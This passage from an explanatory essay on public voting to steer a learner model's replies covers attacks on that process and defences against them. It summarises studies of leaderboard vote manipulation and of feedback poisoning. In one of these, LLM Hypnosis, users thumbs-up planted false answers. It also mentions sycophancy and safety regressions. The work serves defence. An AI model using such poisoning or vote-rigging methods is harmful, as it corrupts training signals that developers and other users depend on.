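| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to 10 copies of a model | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both | 45 places |

These are the largest gains for any model. Nomination typically moved a model up by one to seven places. Ten thousand votes is about a tenth of the dataset. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the number already on the leaderboard, so Arena's main ranking, with more than five million votes, would be much harder to move. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try any of this on the live site.

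### What carries over to a vote on replies

To change a leaderboard, an attacker has to outweigh months or years of accumulated votes. Each public round starts from zero, so a few dozen votes can be enough to decide it. The attacker also doesn't have to wait for a particular contest to come up, because every voter sees the full ballot.

Hiding names doesn't protect the vote from people who care about what a reply recommends. A group that wants the learner to be gentler can read the four replies and vote for the warm one without knowing who wrote it. Only someone who wants a particular proposer to win needs to know which reply it wrote, and a company can recognise its own reply by checking its records.

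The indirect method that Min and colleagues found depends on a ranking, so in a plurality vote, a vote for the questioning reply can't lift the warm reply above the frank one. It would become useful to an attacker again if the developer fitted Bradley–Terry scores to votes from many rounds, whether to train a reward model or to decide which proposers to invite.

Strategic prompting doesn't apply directly here, because the learner writes the message that opens each round. But a proposer could write replies that lead the learner towards the proposer's strongest subjects. For example, a proposer that tends to win rounds about people's feelings might advise the learner to ask about feelings more often. No study described here tested this.

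Strategic nomination carries over most easily to votes on replies, since anyone who can enter several replies can add copies. To defend against this, Fleisig and colleagues adapted the harmonic version of the Borda count, in which a first place earns one point, a second place half a point and a third place a third of a point. On the leaderboard, this reduced the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. In real elections, Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count and Nauru the harmonic version. Researchers have documented strategic voting and nomination in both countries, but the tactics seem far less effective in Nauru.

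However, the harmonic count wouldn't protect the worked ballot of 100 voters. Without a copy, the warm reply wins with 62.3 points, and the frank and questioning replies have 60.5 each. If someone adds a copy of the frank reply that every voter ranks just below the original, the original wins with the same 60.5 points, because the warm reply falls to 57.0 and the questioning one to 55.3. Limiting each company to one reply is a simpler defence, provided that companies can't enter under other names.

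### How a few people's votes reach the weights

Organised users can corrupt a chatbot even when there is no vote. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users coordinated to make it post racist and abusive messages, some of which repeated what they had told it to say. Tay's failure is evidence of how quickly an open channel can attract abuse, but because Tay had no vote, it can't show whether one would have prevented the abuse.

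In a more recent experiment that did use ratings, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed how one ordinary user could change what a model tells other users. The user gets the model to sometimes give a false answer, and gives that answer a thumbs-up when it appears. If the developer later trains on the ratings, the model can become more likely to prefer the false answer in other conversations.

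The researchers tested this on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, using 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker. One goal was to make the model treat an invented jungle animal as real. In multiple-choice tests, it chose the planted answers 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test changed little, so routine testing might not have revealed the problem.

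Adding more ordinary ratings weakened the attack but did not stop it. In a test with false financial news, 1,000 malicious examples raised the model's preference for the false answers from 27% to 85% when mixed with 2,000 ordinary examples, and from 32% to 73% when mixed with 10,000. The attack also made the model more likely to prefer insecure code, but in that test 40% of the 5,000 training examples were malicious.

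The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues' extended 2026 study, *LLM Hypnosis*, reports rates of 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news, compared with 65% and 87% in multiple-choice tests. According to its abstract, the vulnerability appears with DPO as well as with the original training method. The 2025 experiments used only one fairly small model, and commercial developers may already filter out such ratings.

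The ordinary ratings in these experiments were also about unrelated subjects, so nobody contradicted the attacker. In a public round, about a thousand people judge the same replies, and pooling their votes gives real protection. Forty-one accounts voting in ten rounds would cast 410 votes, more than the 200 malicious examples in the first test, but honest voters would cast roughly 10,000 on the same replies.

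Checking each round separately may still not be enough. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can change the record of which reply people preferred, but not the replies themselves. They assumed a reward model that gives each feature of a reply a weight, and asked how few preferences the attacker must reverse to produce a given set of weights.

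What the reward model learns depends on sums across the whole dataset. Suppose that warmth is the only feature, and an attacker wants the reward model to value it more. Reversing ten preferences between replies that differ by one unit of warmth has the same effect as reversing five between replies that differ by two. The attacker can choose whichever changes are easiest, and these may be in rounds that seem unrelated to warmth. There are more combinations to choose from when the reward model has few features and many votes. This assumes the attacker knows all the recorded preferences, so real attacks would probably be less efficient. Publishing every vote for the sake of openness would make that assumption more realistic.

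### Making false accounts expensive

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + preparation

Preparing to attack a leaderboard includes building a classifier to identify the models. In a public round, an attacker who only cares what the replies recommend can skip this step. If accounts cost 5 dollars each (an invented price), 41 accounts cost 205 dollars, or about 5 dollars a round if the attacker uses them in 40 rounds.

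Verifying voters' identities makes each fake account more expensive. An email address is easy to create, a phone number costs more, and an official identity document is harder still to fake. Honest voters usually have one of these already, so verification may cost them nothing. But some people have no suitable document, and others won't give one to an AI company. Huang and colleagues point out that people may also vote differently when they are not anonymous. A separate organisation could check documents and give the developer only a code for each voter, which would reduce the privacy risk but add expense.

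Rate limits restrict how much each account can do, so the attacker needs more accounts. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary behaviour, such as the median number of actions per user. This works better on a leaderboard, where an attacker needs thousands of actions, than in a round where everyone already has only one vote. A developer could instead let each account vote in only one round in ten. The attacker would then need 410 accounts to cast 41 votes in every round. But the limit would also frustrate the most committed honest voters, who are the most likely to have followed the conversation.

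The site can also make each action more expensive. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, adds a small cost to every vote, but attackers can pay services to solve it. On a leaderboard, rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt. That defence wouldn't help in a public round, because the learner writes the message and everyone judges the same replies.

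### Inviting voters at random

The developer can keep a register of voters and invite a random selection to each round, rather than letting anyone vote in any round. If the register has 20,000 accounts and all 1,000 people invited vote, an attacker with 41 accounts would have about two votes per round. Overturning a split of 52 to 48 would take about 40 of the 1,000 votes, so the attacker would need about 800 accounts on the register.

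Low turnout sharply weakens this defence. If only one in ten honest people responds, the developer must invite about 10,000 of the 20,000 to get 1,000 votes. The attacker's accounts always respond, so about 80 are enough, because about half of them will be invited. Random invitations therefore work best when the developer pays people for their time or gives them another good reason to respond.

The register also needs protection, since an attacker can fill it with false accounts before the first round. With random invitations, interested people can't vote whenever they want, and a round may take days to reach enough voters. None of the leaderboard studies measured how well this defence works in practice, so these estimates rest only on arithmetic.

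### Hiding names and looking for suspicious votes

Hiding the proposers' names keeps honest voters impartial and has almost no downside, but it does less to stop an attacker, who can often tell which model wrote a reply. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with more than 80% precision, and other models about 40 to 50% of the time. They also recommend that leaderboards stop people from viewing many contests without voting, because an attacker can otherwise wait for the favoured model to appear.

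Another defence is to look for accounts that vote unusually. Huang and colleagues compared each account's votes with the pattern expected from honest users. Their test could catch an attacker who supported one model and voted at random in the other contests. It failed when the attacker followed the published ranking in those contests, because those votes looked ordinary.

To catch this second attacker, the researchers simulated a leaderboard that published slightly altered scores. An attacker who copied the altered scores would vote differently from honest voters, who were unaware of the changes. Larger alterations made attackers easier to catch but made the public ranking less accurate. In a developmental conversation, publishing false vote counts would undermine the trust that the defence is supposed to protect.

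Min and colleagues tested three defences and found that attackers could get around all of them. Suspending accounts that repeated the same vote too often removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack, but an attacker could escape detection by varying the votes. A test for unusual voting patterns caught a more advanced attack until the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally. The detection rate then fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The third defence discarded votes for models that were expected to lose. Even with a strict setting, the strongest attacks moved a model up six or seven places. This filter also discards honest votes whenever people disagree with the established ranking.

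Such tests have less data to use in a public round, because new replies have no record of past wins. The developer can still look for accounts that join at the same time or vote alike round after round. However, members of an online writing group may also join together and agree about most questions. The developer should therefore treat an unusual pattern as a reason to investigate, and let people appeal before removing their votes. To investigate, the developer must also record how each account votes over time, which makes the ballot less private.

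### Acting more slowly on close results

Delaying training gives the developer time to find fraud before it changes the learner's weights. The winning reply can enter the conversation at once, while the developer holds the votes for a few weeks before training on them. If the developer finds false accounts in that time, it can remove their votes from every round and train on the rest. The delay makes the learner improve more slowly. It also can't undo the effect on the conversation, where later messages may already build on a reply that should have lost.

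The developer could also protect the conversation by treating a narrow lead as a tie. Suppose a reply needs a lead of more than 50 votes to win outright, and otherwise the learner reads both replies. In the 520 to 480 round, the attacker would then need 91 extra votes instead of 41 to make the warm reply the sole winner. But this rule would make a clear result easier to spoil. If the frank reply leads by 550 to 450, an attacker needs 151 extra votes to make the warm reply the sole winner but only 50 to force a tie.

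A lottery weighted by votes also gives attackers less reason to target close rounds. In the 520 to 480 round, 41 extra votes raise the warm reply's chance of winning only from 48% to 50%. But extra votes then have some effect in every round, even those with a safe winner under majority vote.

### Capping each voter's influence

The developer could cap how much one account can affect the training, for example by giving each voter a total weight of 1, however many rounds they vote in. The 41 accounts would then have a combined weight of 41 instead of 410. Honest people who vote often would also lose influence, even if their experience makes them better judges.

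Per-account caps work only if each account belongs to a different person, since an attacker can avoid them by opening more accounts. A cap on accounts that share a network address would limit some of these extra accounts, but it would also affect students in the same university residence. The developer can also limit the influence of each subject. To counter strategic prompting, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. In a public process, this would stop many rounds about criticism from outweighing the other subjects the model has to learn.

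### Rewarding truthful votes

Real people with one account each can also distort a result by misreporting what they want. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by doing this. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies training on comparisons from people, called labellers, who want different things from a model. It proves that a single dishonest labeller can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a labeller who disagrees with all the others gains influence by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

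Fully preventing strategic voting can greatly reduce how much voters benefit from the result. With k labellers, any strategyproof method (one in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences) can in the worst case achieve as little as 1/k of the highest possible average benefit. For 1,000 voters, that is a thousandth, though ordinary votes may do far better. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and everyone else may dislike the result.

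Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature, allows for uncertainty in the estimates and takes the median for each feature, because exaggeration has little effect on a median. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons.

A median also limits the damage from false accounts. If 1,000 people are lined up by how frank they want the model to be, 41 false votes at one end move the median by only about 20 places. But the method needs many comparisons from each person, and many people vote only a few times. Its guarantees also require that the model can adjust every feature separately, so they don't apply if the model can't become franker without becoming less warm.

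Other methods reward people for being right. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give each worker a weight that depends on past accuracy. Workers report how likely they think it is that one of two answers is correct. Once the truth is known, the system updates each weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

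The number α sets how quickly inaccurate workers lose influence. Suppose a worker thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty gives 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. The worker therefore expects to keep more influence by reporting honestly.

Small changes to the rule can destroy the incentive to be honest. In an example from Hao and Duan, the truth is either 0 or 1, and a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of it, 0.5 for one within 0.5 and nothing otherwise. A worker who believes there is a 60% chance that the truth is 1 expects a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 60% and 0.6 from reporting 80%. Hao and Duan also proved that workers can gain by lying when a system judges reliability by agreement with the majority. Chorus gave workers a similar incentive to lie by awarding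 points for backing the winning reply.

In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to recognise whether radio channels were busy, and their method did better than the alternatives they tried, including a median. The method can tolerate some mistakes in checking the answers, but it doesn't suit questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether the learner should have been frank about the short story.

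A public vote should not end with one person holding 90% of the influence. Weighting people by their past accuracy would suit a narrower task, such as predicting whether a user will say that the advice helped. Even then, an attacker could build a good record on easy predictions and use the resulting weight in an important round, so the developer should not apply weights earned on predictions to votes about values.

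Payments could also reward truthful reports, and Hao and Duan list several proposals for training language models this way. Peer prediction, a related approach, scores each person's answer by comparing it with other people's, so nobody has to know the truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. In a public vote, paying people for each vote would also give them a new reason to open fake accounts.

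### Keeping the vote open

No defence can keep out an attacker with enough money. Huang and colleagues note that such an attacker could hire many real people, whose votes would look legitimate. A developer can only make the attack cost more than the result is worth. This is easier when a round of voting affects one experimental assistant than when it will help train a model with millions of users.

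The developer also has to distinguish capture from ordinary campaigning. If 41 members of a writing group read the replies and vote for the warm one, the result may be unrepresentative, but they haven't cheated, because an open vote invites anyone to take part. Rules that ban false identities and paid votes but allow campaigning would treat them fairly. Identity checks strict enough to stop every false account might exclude more honest people than false accounts.

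One compromise is to let anyone propose topics, comment and cast an advisory vote, while randomly invited voters with verified identities make the binding decision. The developer can then compare the two results. With 500 invited voters, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If 70% of the open vote but only 48% of the invited voters favour the warm reply, the gap is probably not due to chance, though honest campaigning may explain it. A panel of this size can't settle a 52 to 48 split, so the developer should invite more voters or let the learner read both replies.

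## Testing whether the process did what was intended

A developer can keep out false accounts and count every vote correctly, yet still not know whether the public improved the learner. Suppose a developmental conversation runs for forty rounds with 1,000 voters in each, and the learner ends up giving frank, considerate advice. The 40,000 votes show precisely what people thought of the replies they saw, but they amount to only one test of the process because they all belong to one conversation. If the warm reply had won the third round, people would have voted on different replies from then on, and the learner might have turned out differently.

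Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, illustrate the problem with Harry Potter. Eight publishers rejected the first book before it sold millions of copies. Sales figures can't show whether it was bound to succeed, because history happened only once. Testing that would require rerunning the world several times from publication day, which is impossible. A developer can run this kind of test on a learner by starting again from a copy.

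### Eight copies of a music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several copies of the same small music market side by side. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine copies. In one, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

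The researchers ran the experiment twice with different visitors, about 700 in each world and 1,400 in the version without counts. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the worlds listed the most downloaded songs first.

To measure how much the outcome depended on luck, they compared each song's share of downloads in all 28 possible pairs of worlds:

unpredictability of a song = sum of the differences in its share / 28

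A song with the same share in every world scores zero. Shares would differ somewhat even if visitors didn't influence each other, so the researchers also split the visitors who saw no counts into random halves a thousand times and measured the differences between the halves.

The worlds differed more than the random halves did, and popular songs also took a larger share of the downloads in them. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs do equally well and close to 1 when a single song takes everything, was between 0.28 and 0.42 for the worlds in the first experiment and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the second. Sorting the songs by popularity also raised unpredictability by about 50%, although that increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The songs that people liked best without seeing counts still rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well,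 but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and Watts later repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors. The worlds were about as unequal as before, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. The songs' average ranks correlated at 0.93 between the first two experiments, which had similar visitors but different page layouts, and at only 0.52 between the second and third, which had the same layout but different visitors. The layout mostly affected how much more popular the top songs were than the rest, while the choice of visitors affected which songs were at the top.

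An early lead could also fade. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the researchers showed new visitors an inverted popularity ranking of the songs. The false popularity became real for most songs, though some of the best-liked ones eventually recovered. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that in 15 of the 16 worlds, later downloads matched people's independent tastes better than earlier ones had.

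In a developmental conversation, a reply has less chance to recover than a song does, because a song stays available while a losing reply disappears after one round. But much of the luck in the music market came from showing people the counts. If a developer hides running totals, copies of a conversation will differ mainly because of close votes and the different paths that follow them. How much they will differ is unknown and can't be estimated from the music experiment.

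Simulated voters can't reliably predict how a human vote will develop. Hashemi and colleagues gave a text version of the music task to populations of agents built on 13 AI models. For every model, when the songs were sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later results better than the songs' independent appeal did. On average, the AI populations did not correct themselves as the human groups had. The AI agents read lyrics instead of hearing songs, so the comparison with people is rough, but a trial run with AI voters could be badly wrong.

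### A proposed trial

The trial described here is a proposal. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, but nobody appears to have combined them. Anyone running the trial should use a pilot to check figures such as eight copies and forty rounds.

The developer first publishes the question, the measures and the stopping rules. The developer then makes 32 identical copies of the learner and assigns eight to each of four arms, which differ only in how the winning reply is chosen.

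| Arm | Who picks the reply | What the arm helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Open vote | Anyone who turns up | What an ordinary public vote does to the learner |
| Panel | People selected to match the population | How much self-selection matters |
| Experts | Editors and writing teachers, for the short-story case | Whether specialists choose better advice |
| Random | A computer, with equal chances for all four replies | What would have happened without any judgement |

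Every copy starts from the same message. The same four proposers write the candidate replies throughout. Their weights and instructions are fixed, and they have no access to the votes. The conversations will soon diverge, so the ballots will differ, but no arm will have better proposers than another. Voters see the replies in shuffled order, without names or running totals.

The site assigns each voter to one copy at random and keeps them there, because someone who knows two copies can carry information between them. Salganik and colleagues sent returning visitors back to their original world for the same reason. The open vote and the panel should also have equal numbers of voters in each round, so that any difference between their results isn't due to the number of voters.

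The random arm is useful because its learners also spend forty rounds talking to four capable models, which might improve them no matter who picks the replies. If the open vote does no better than the random draw, the voting has added nothing the trial can detect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used a similar control in training a model to reason in Greek. With real rewards, the share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%. With random rewards, it stayed flat, so training alone could not explain the improvement.

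In the first stage, the developer does not change the weights and asks each learner test questions while its conversation is still in context. Forty rounds are enough for this but far too few for training. A second stage with 2,000 rounds per copy and 100 voters per round would take 1.6 million votes for a single arm, so it is worth running only if the first stage finds a promising difference. In the second stage, each arm should supply the same number of preference pairs. Otherwise, the arm with the most votes might do best only because it has more data.

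### What to measure

The main measure should be whether people who did not vote prefer the resulting learner. Researchers can recruit a new representative sample and use the method of Petrova and colleagues, in which a person sends the same messages to two anonymous models at once and then chooses between them. Here the two models would be learners from different arms. Showing the new sample some of the old ballots would cost less, but it would test only whether people agree with the votes.

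People can't judge everything by voting. In the Petrova study, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, while 10% of comparisons of the models overall did. Accuracy, sycophancy and safety therefore need their own tests.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three sycophancy tests that each produce a percentage. The first, SycEval, uses questions with known answers and measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when it is disputed. The model's first answers also provide a measure of its accuracy. The second test measures how often the model repeats an opinion the user has expressed. The third, ELEPHANT, measures how far the model protects the user's self-image, and scores human-written answers in the same way for comparison.

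A learner that has moved towards frankness might do well on such tests by becoming cold. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) argues that ELEPHANT can count justified warmth as sycophancy. Its test has 500 scenarios in which a simulated user puts pressure on the model over five exchanges. A judge model gives separate scores for giving in and for responding properly to the user's feelings. The eight models tested tended to give in under pressure or, when told to put accuracy first, to become dismissive. In the short-story case, the learner should keep its opinion that the ending is weak when the writer protests, and still recognise her disappointment.

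Human raters can check the judge model with *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire tested on 877 people and designed for conversations with no right answer. It measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Ratings of sycophancy tended to rise with ratings of empathy, so a developer who reduces one will probably affect the other.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured safety by counting how many of 440 harmful requests a model fulfilled. Fine-tuning two small models on harmless questions and answers made both fulfil more of these requests. A drop in safety after training is therefore evidence against the public vote only if it is larger than the drop in the random arm.

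Some failures appear only in longer exchanges. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model plays out scenarios with the model under test and another checks for deception, sycophancy or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to stop models from recognising that they are being tested. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops Petri, so the tool is somewhat independent of AI companies.

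The trial should also report results for each group of users, because an average can mislead, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group want frank advice. A model that is frank with 20% of the first group and 80% of the second matches the overall 50 to 50 split but is wrong by 60 percentage points in each group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) adds that training a model to share a group's opinions can change its sycophancy on unrelated subjects, and recommends reporting both effects for every group.

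The spread between copies also needs to be measured, and the formula from the music experiment works for this. Suppose four copies in an arm give frank advice to 70% of test users and the other four to 30%. The arm's average is a balanced 50%, although no copy is balanced. Of the 28 pairs of copies, 16 differ by 40 points and 12 don't differ at all, so the average difference is 23 points. A developer who ran only one copy would have seen either the 70% or the 30% result and mistaken it for the public's choice.

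The trial compares three arms with the random one on six measures, which makes 18 tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 60%. The developer should therefore name one main measure in advance and treat unexpected results on the other measures as questions for a later trial.

### How many copies

Models trained on the same data can still differ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model three times on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the adapter and the order of the examples. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had already spent weeks building five new datasets to explain differences smaller than this spread. In *CaveBench* (2026), two models trained by the same method on the same preferences scored 35.0% and 41.5% on one type of question.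 Researchers often miss such variation because, as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) points out, testing one model many times is much cheaper than training another.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for how many copies each arm needs:

copies per arm = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between copies in the same arm, and Δ is the smallest difference between arms that the trial should detect. The constants are set for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ. With σ at 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 copies and detecting one of 3.2 points takes 40. Eight copies would be enough to detect a difference of about 7 points.

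The value of σ could be quite different in this trial. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found about six times as much variation between seeds in some set-ups as in others. The voters also add variation. When Liu and colleagues assigned the same people to judging tasks in six neutral ways, the resulting models disagreed on an average of 0.2% to 13.3% of decisions, depending on the dataset. A pilot should therefore measure σ first. Adding test questions won't reduce the differences between copies, and neither will adding voters once every round has a clear winner.

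The developer should report how many times it ran the process, whatever the number. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a reporting standard for simulations with AI agents, has researchers report how many times they repeated the process and what they measured variation across. It also distinguishes studies that report a single run from those that don't report the number of runs.

### How many votes in a round

Suppose the public prefers the frank reply to the warm one by 52% to 48%. To tell this from an even split at 95% confidence, the margin of error must be no more than 2 percentage points. The number of votes needed is

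1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 2,401

or about 2,400. This assumes a random sample and no weighting. Weights that halve the effective sample size would double the requirement to about 4,800 votes.

Even 2,400 votes will establish the lead only half the time, because a sample is as likely to fall below 52% as above it. A sample of that size will pick the right winner more often than it will prove the lead.

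| Votes in the round | Margin of error | Chance that the 52% reply wins | Chance that its lead is statistically clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 81% | 14% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 90% | 24% |
| 2,400 | ±2.0 points | 98% | 50% |
| 6,600 | ±1.2 points | over 99% | 90% |

A mistake about a 52 to 48 split does little harm in a single round, since almost as many people wanted the other reply, but small margins matter more over forty rounds. If people lean towards the gentler reply by 52 to 48 in every round, 1,000 voters per round will choose it in about 36 of the 40, compared with about 20 if the public were evenly divided. A bias of two points, perhaps from the replies' style or from who votes, could therefore determine much of the conversation even though most individual rounds showed no clear lead. Retraining the learner after every round could compound the bias.

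The developer can look for such a bias by pooling the rounds. Someone who doesn't know the results marks the gentler reply on each ballot, and the developer adds up the votes for those replies. With 40,000 votes, the margin of error is about half a percentage point if different people vote in each round, but much larger if the same 1,000 people vote every time.

At two minutes per vote and the £9 an hour that Petrova and colleagues paid, a panel arm with eight copies, forty rounds and 2,400 votes per round would cost about £230,000. Using 500 votes per round would reduce the cost to £48,000, and a reply with 60% support would still almost always win. Since the trial compares arms, the money saved would be better spent on more copies.

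### Records, stopping and starting again

After each round, the developer should publish the ballot, the totals, the removed replies and any weights applied to the votes. It should also keep a private record of who received which ballot and which versions of the proposers were used, along with a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the learner and its conversation. Salganik's *musiclab* says that the project's data are public in anonymised form. In a live trial, the developer should hold back individual votes until the end, because attackers could use them to plan attacks.

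If a round goes wrong, the developer can return to the checkpoint before it and hold the vote again. This erases every later round in that copy, so the conditions for doing it need to be narrow and fixed in advance. Reasonable grounds are a faulty ballot, too few voters, or enough confirmed false votes to have changed the winner. The developer should not repeat a vote because the result was unwelcome. The developer also should not drop a whole copy because its conversation went badly, since one purpose of the trial is to find out how often that happens.

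Salganik and colleagues let everyone take part, because barring people would have given them a reason to lie, but they flagged doubtful data and left it out of the analysis. The operators of a voting site can do the same while a round is open. If they confirm fraud only after several more rounds, the developer should keep the affected copy running and report the results with and without that copy.

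When the trial reaches the training stage, a delay of a few weeks before any weights change leaves time for these checks. The developer then tests the new learner before it replaces the old one. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy in this way before the GPT-4o update. The threshold for stopping has to allow for chance. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, one of five identically trained copies fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%. A five-point rise might therefore be due to chance alone. It would be better to pause training after such a rise, repeat the test, and stop if the arm as a whole had become less safe than the random arm.

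Stopping a trial early because the vote seems to be working is riskier. If the vote has no effect, a developer who checks ten times during the trial and stops at the first result that passes the 5% test has about a 19% chance of announcing one anyway. The developer should check safety often but wait until the planned end of the trial to compare benefits.

### Who may overrule the voters

Someone must be able to block a reply that would cause serious harm, even if 90% of voters chose it. The developer could give this power to two people, one from outside the company, who must agree and publish their reasons. They should be able to reject a winner but not name its replacement. If they could reject replies until only one of the four remained, they would in effect be choosing it, so a rejection should lead to a new ballot with new replies.

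In the trial, the same two people should review the winning replies from every arm without knowing which arm each came from. How often they block replies from each arm is then another result. If they block publicly chosen replies as often as randomly chosen ones, the voters aren't filtering out harm.

An override weakens the claim that the public decided, and the number of overrides is a poor measure of how much. If the only override in forty rounds comes in the third, every later round builds on the reviewers' decision. If all the overrides concern criticism of the developer, the public has had no real say on that subject. Even an unused power to override can have an effect if the people who brief the proposers avoid replies they expect the reviewers to reject. The developer can estimate the effect of an override by continuing the blocked version in a sealed copy, with its own voters and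 no real users, and comparing the two learners.

Dai argues for public feedback on the premise that decision makers don't usually listen to the public. Voters who see an unexplained override will have good reason to think this process is no different. The developer would do better to make a smaller claim that the records support. For example, it could say that voters chose 38 of the 40 replies from ballots the developer had screened, and that reviewers blocked the other two winners for reasons anyone can read.
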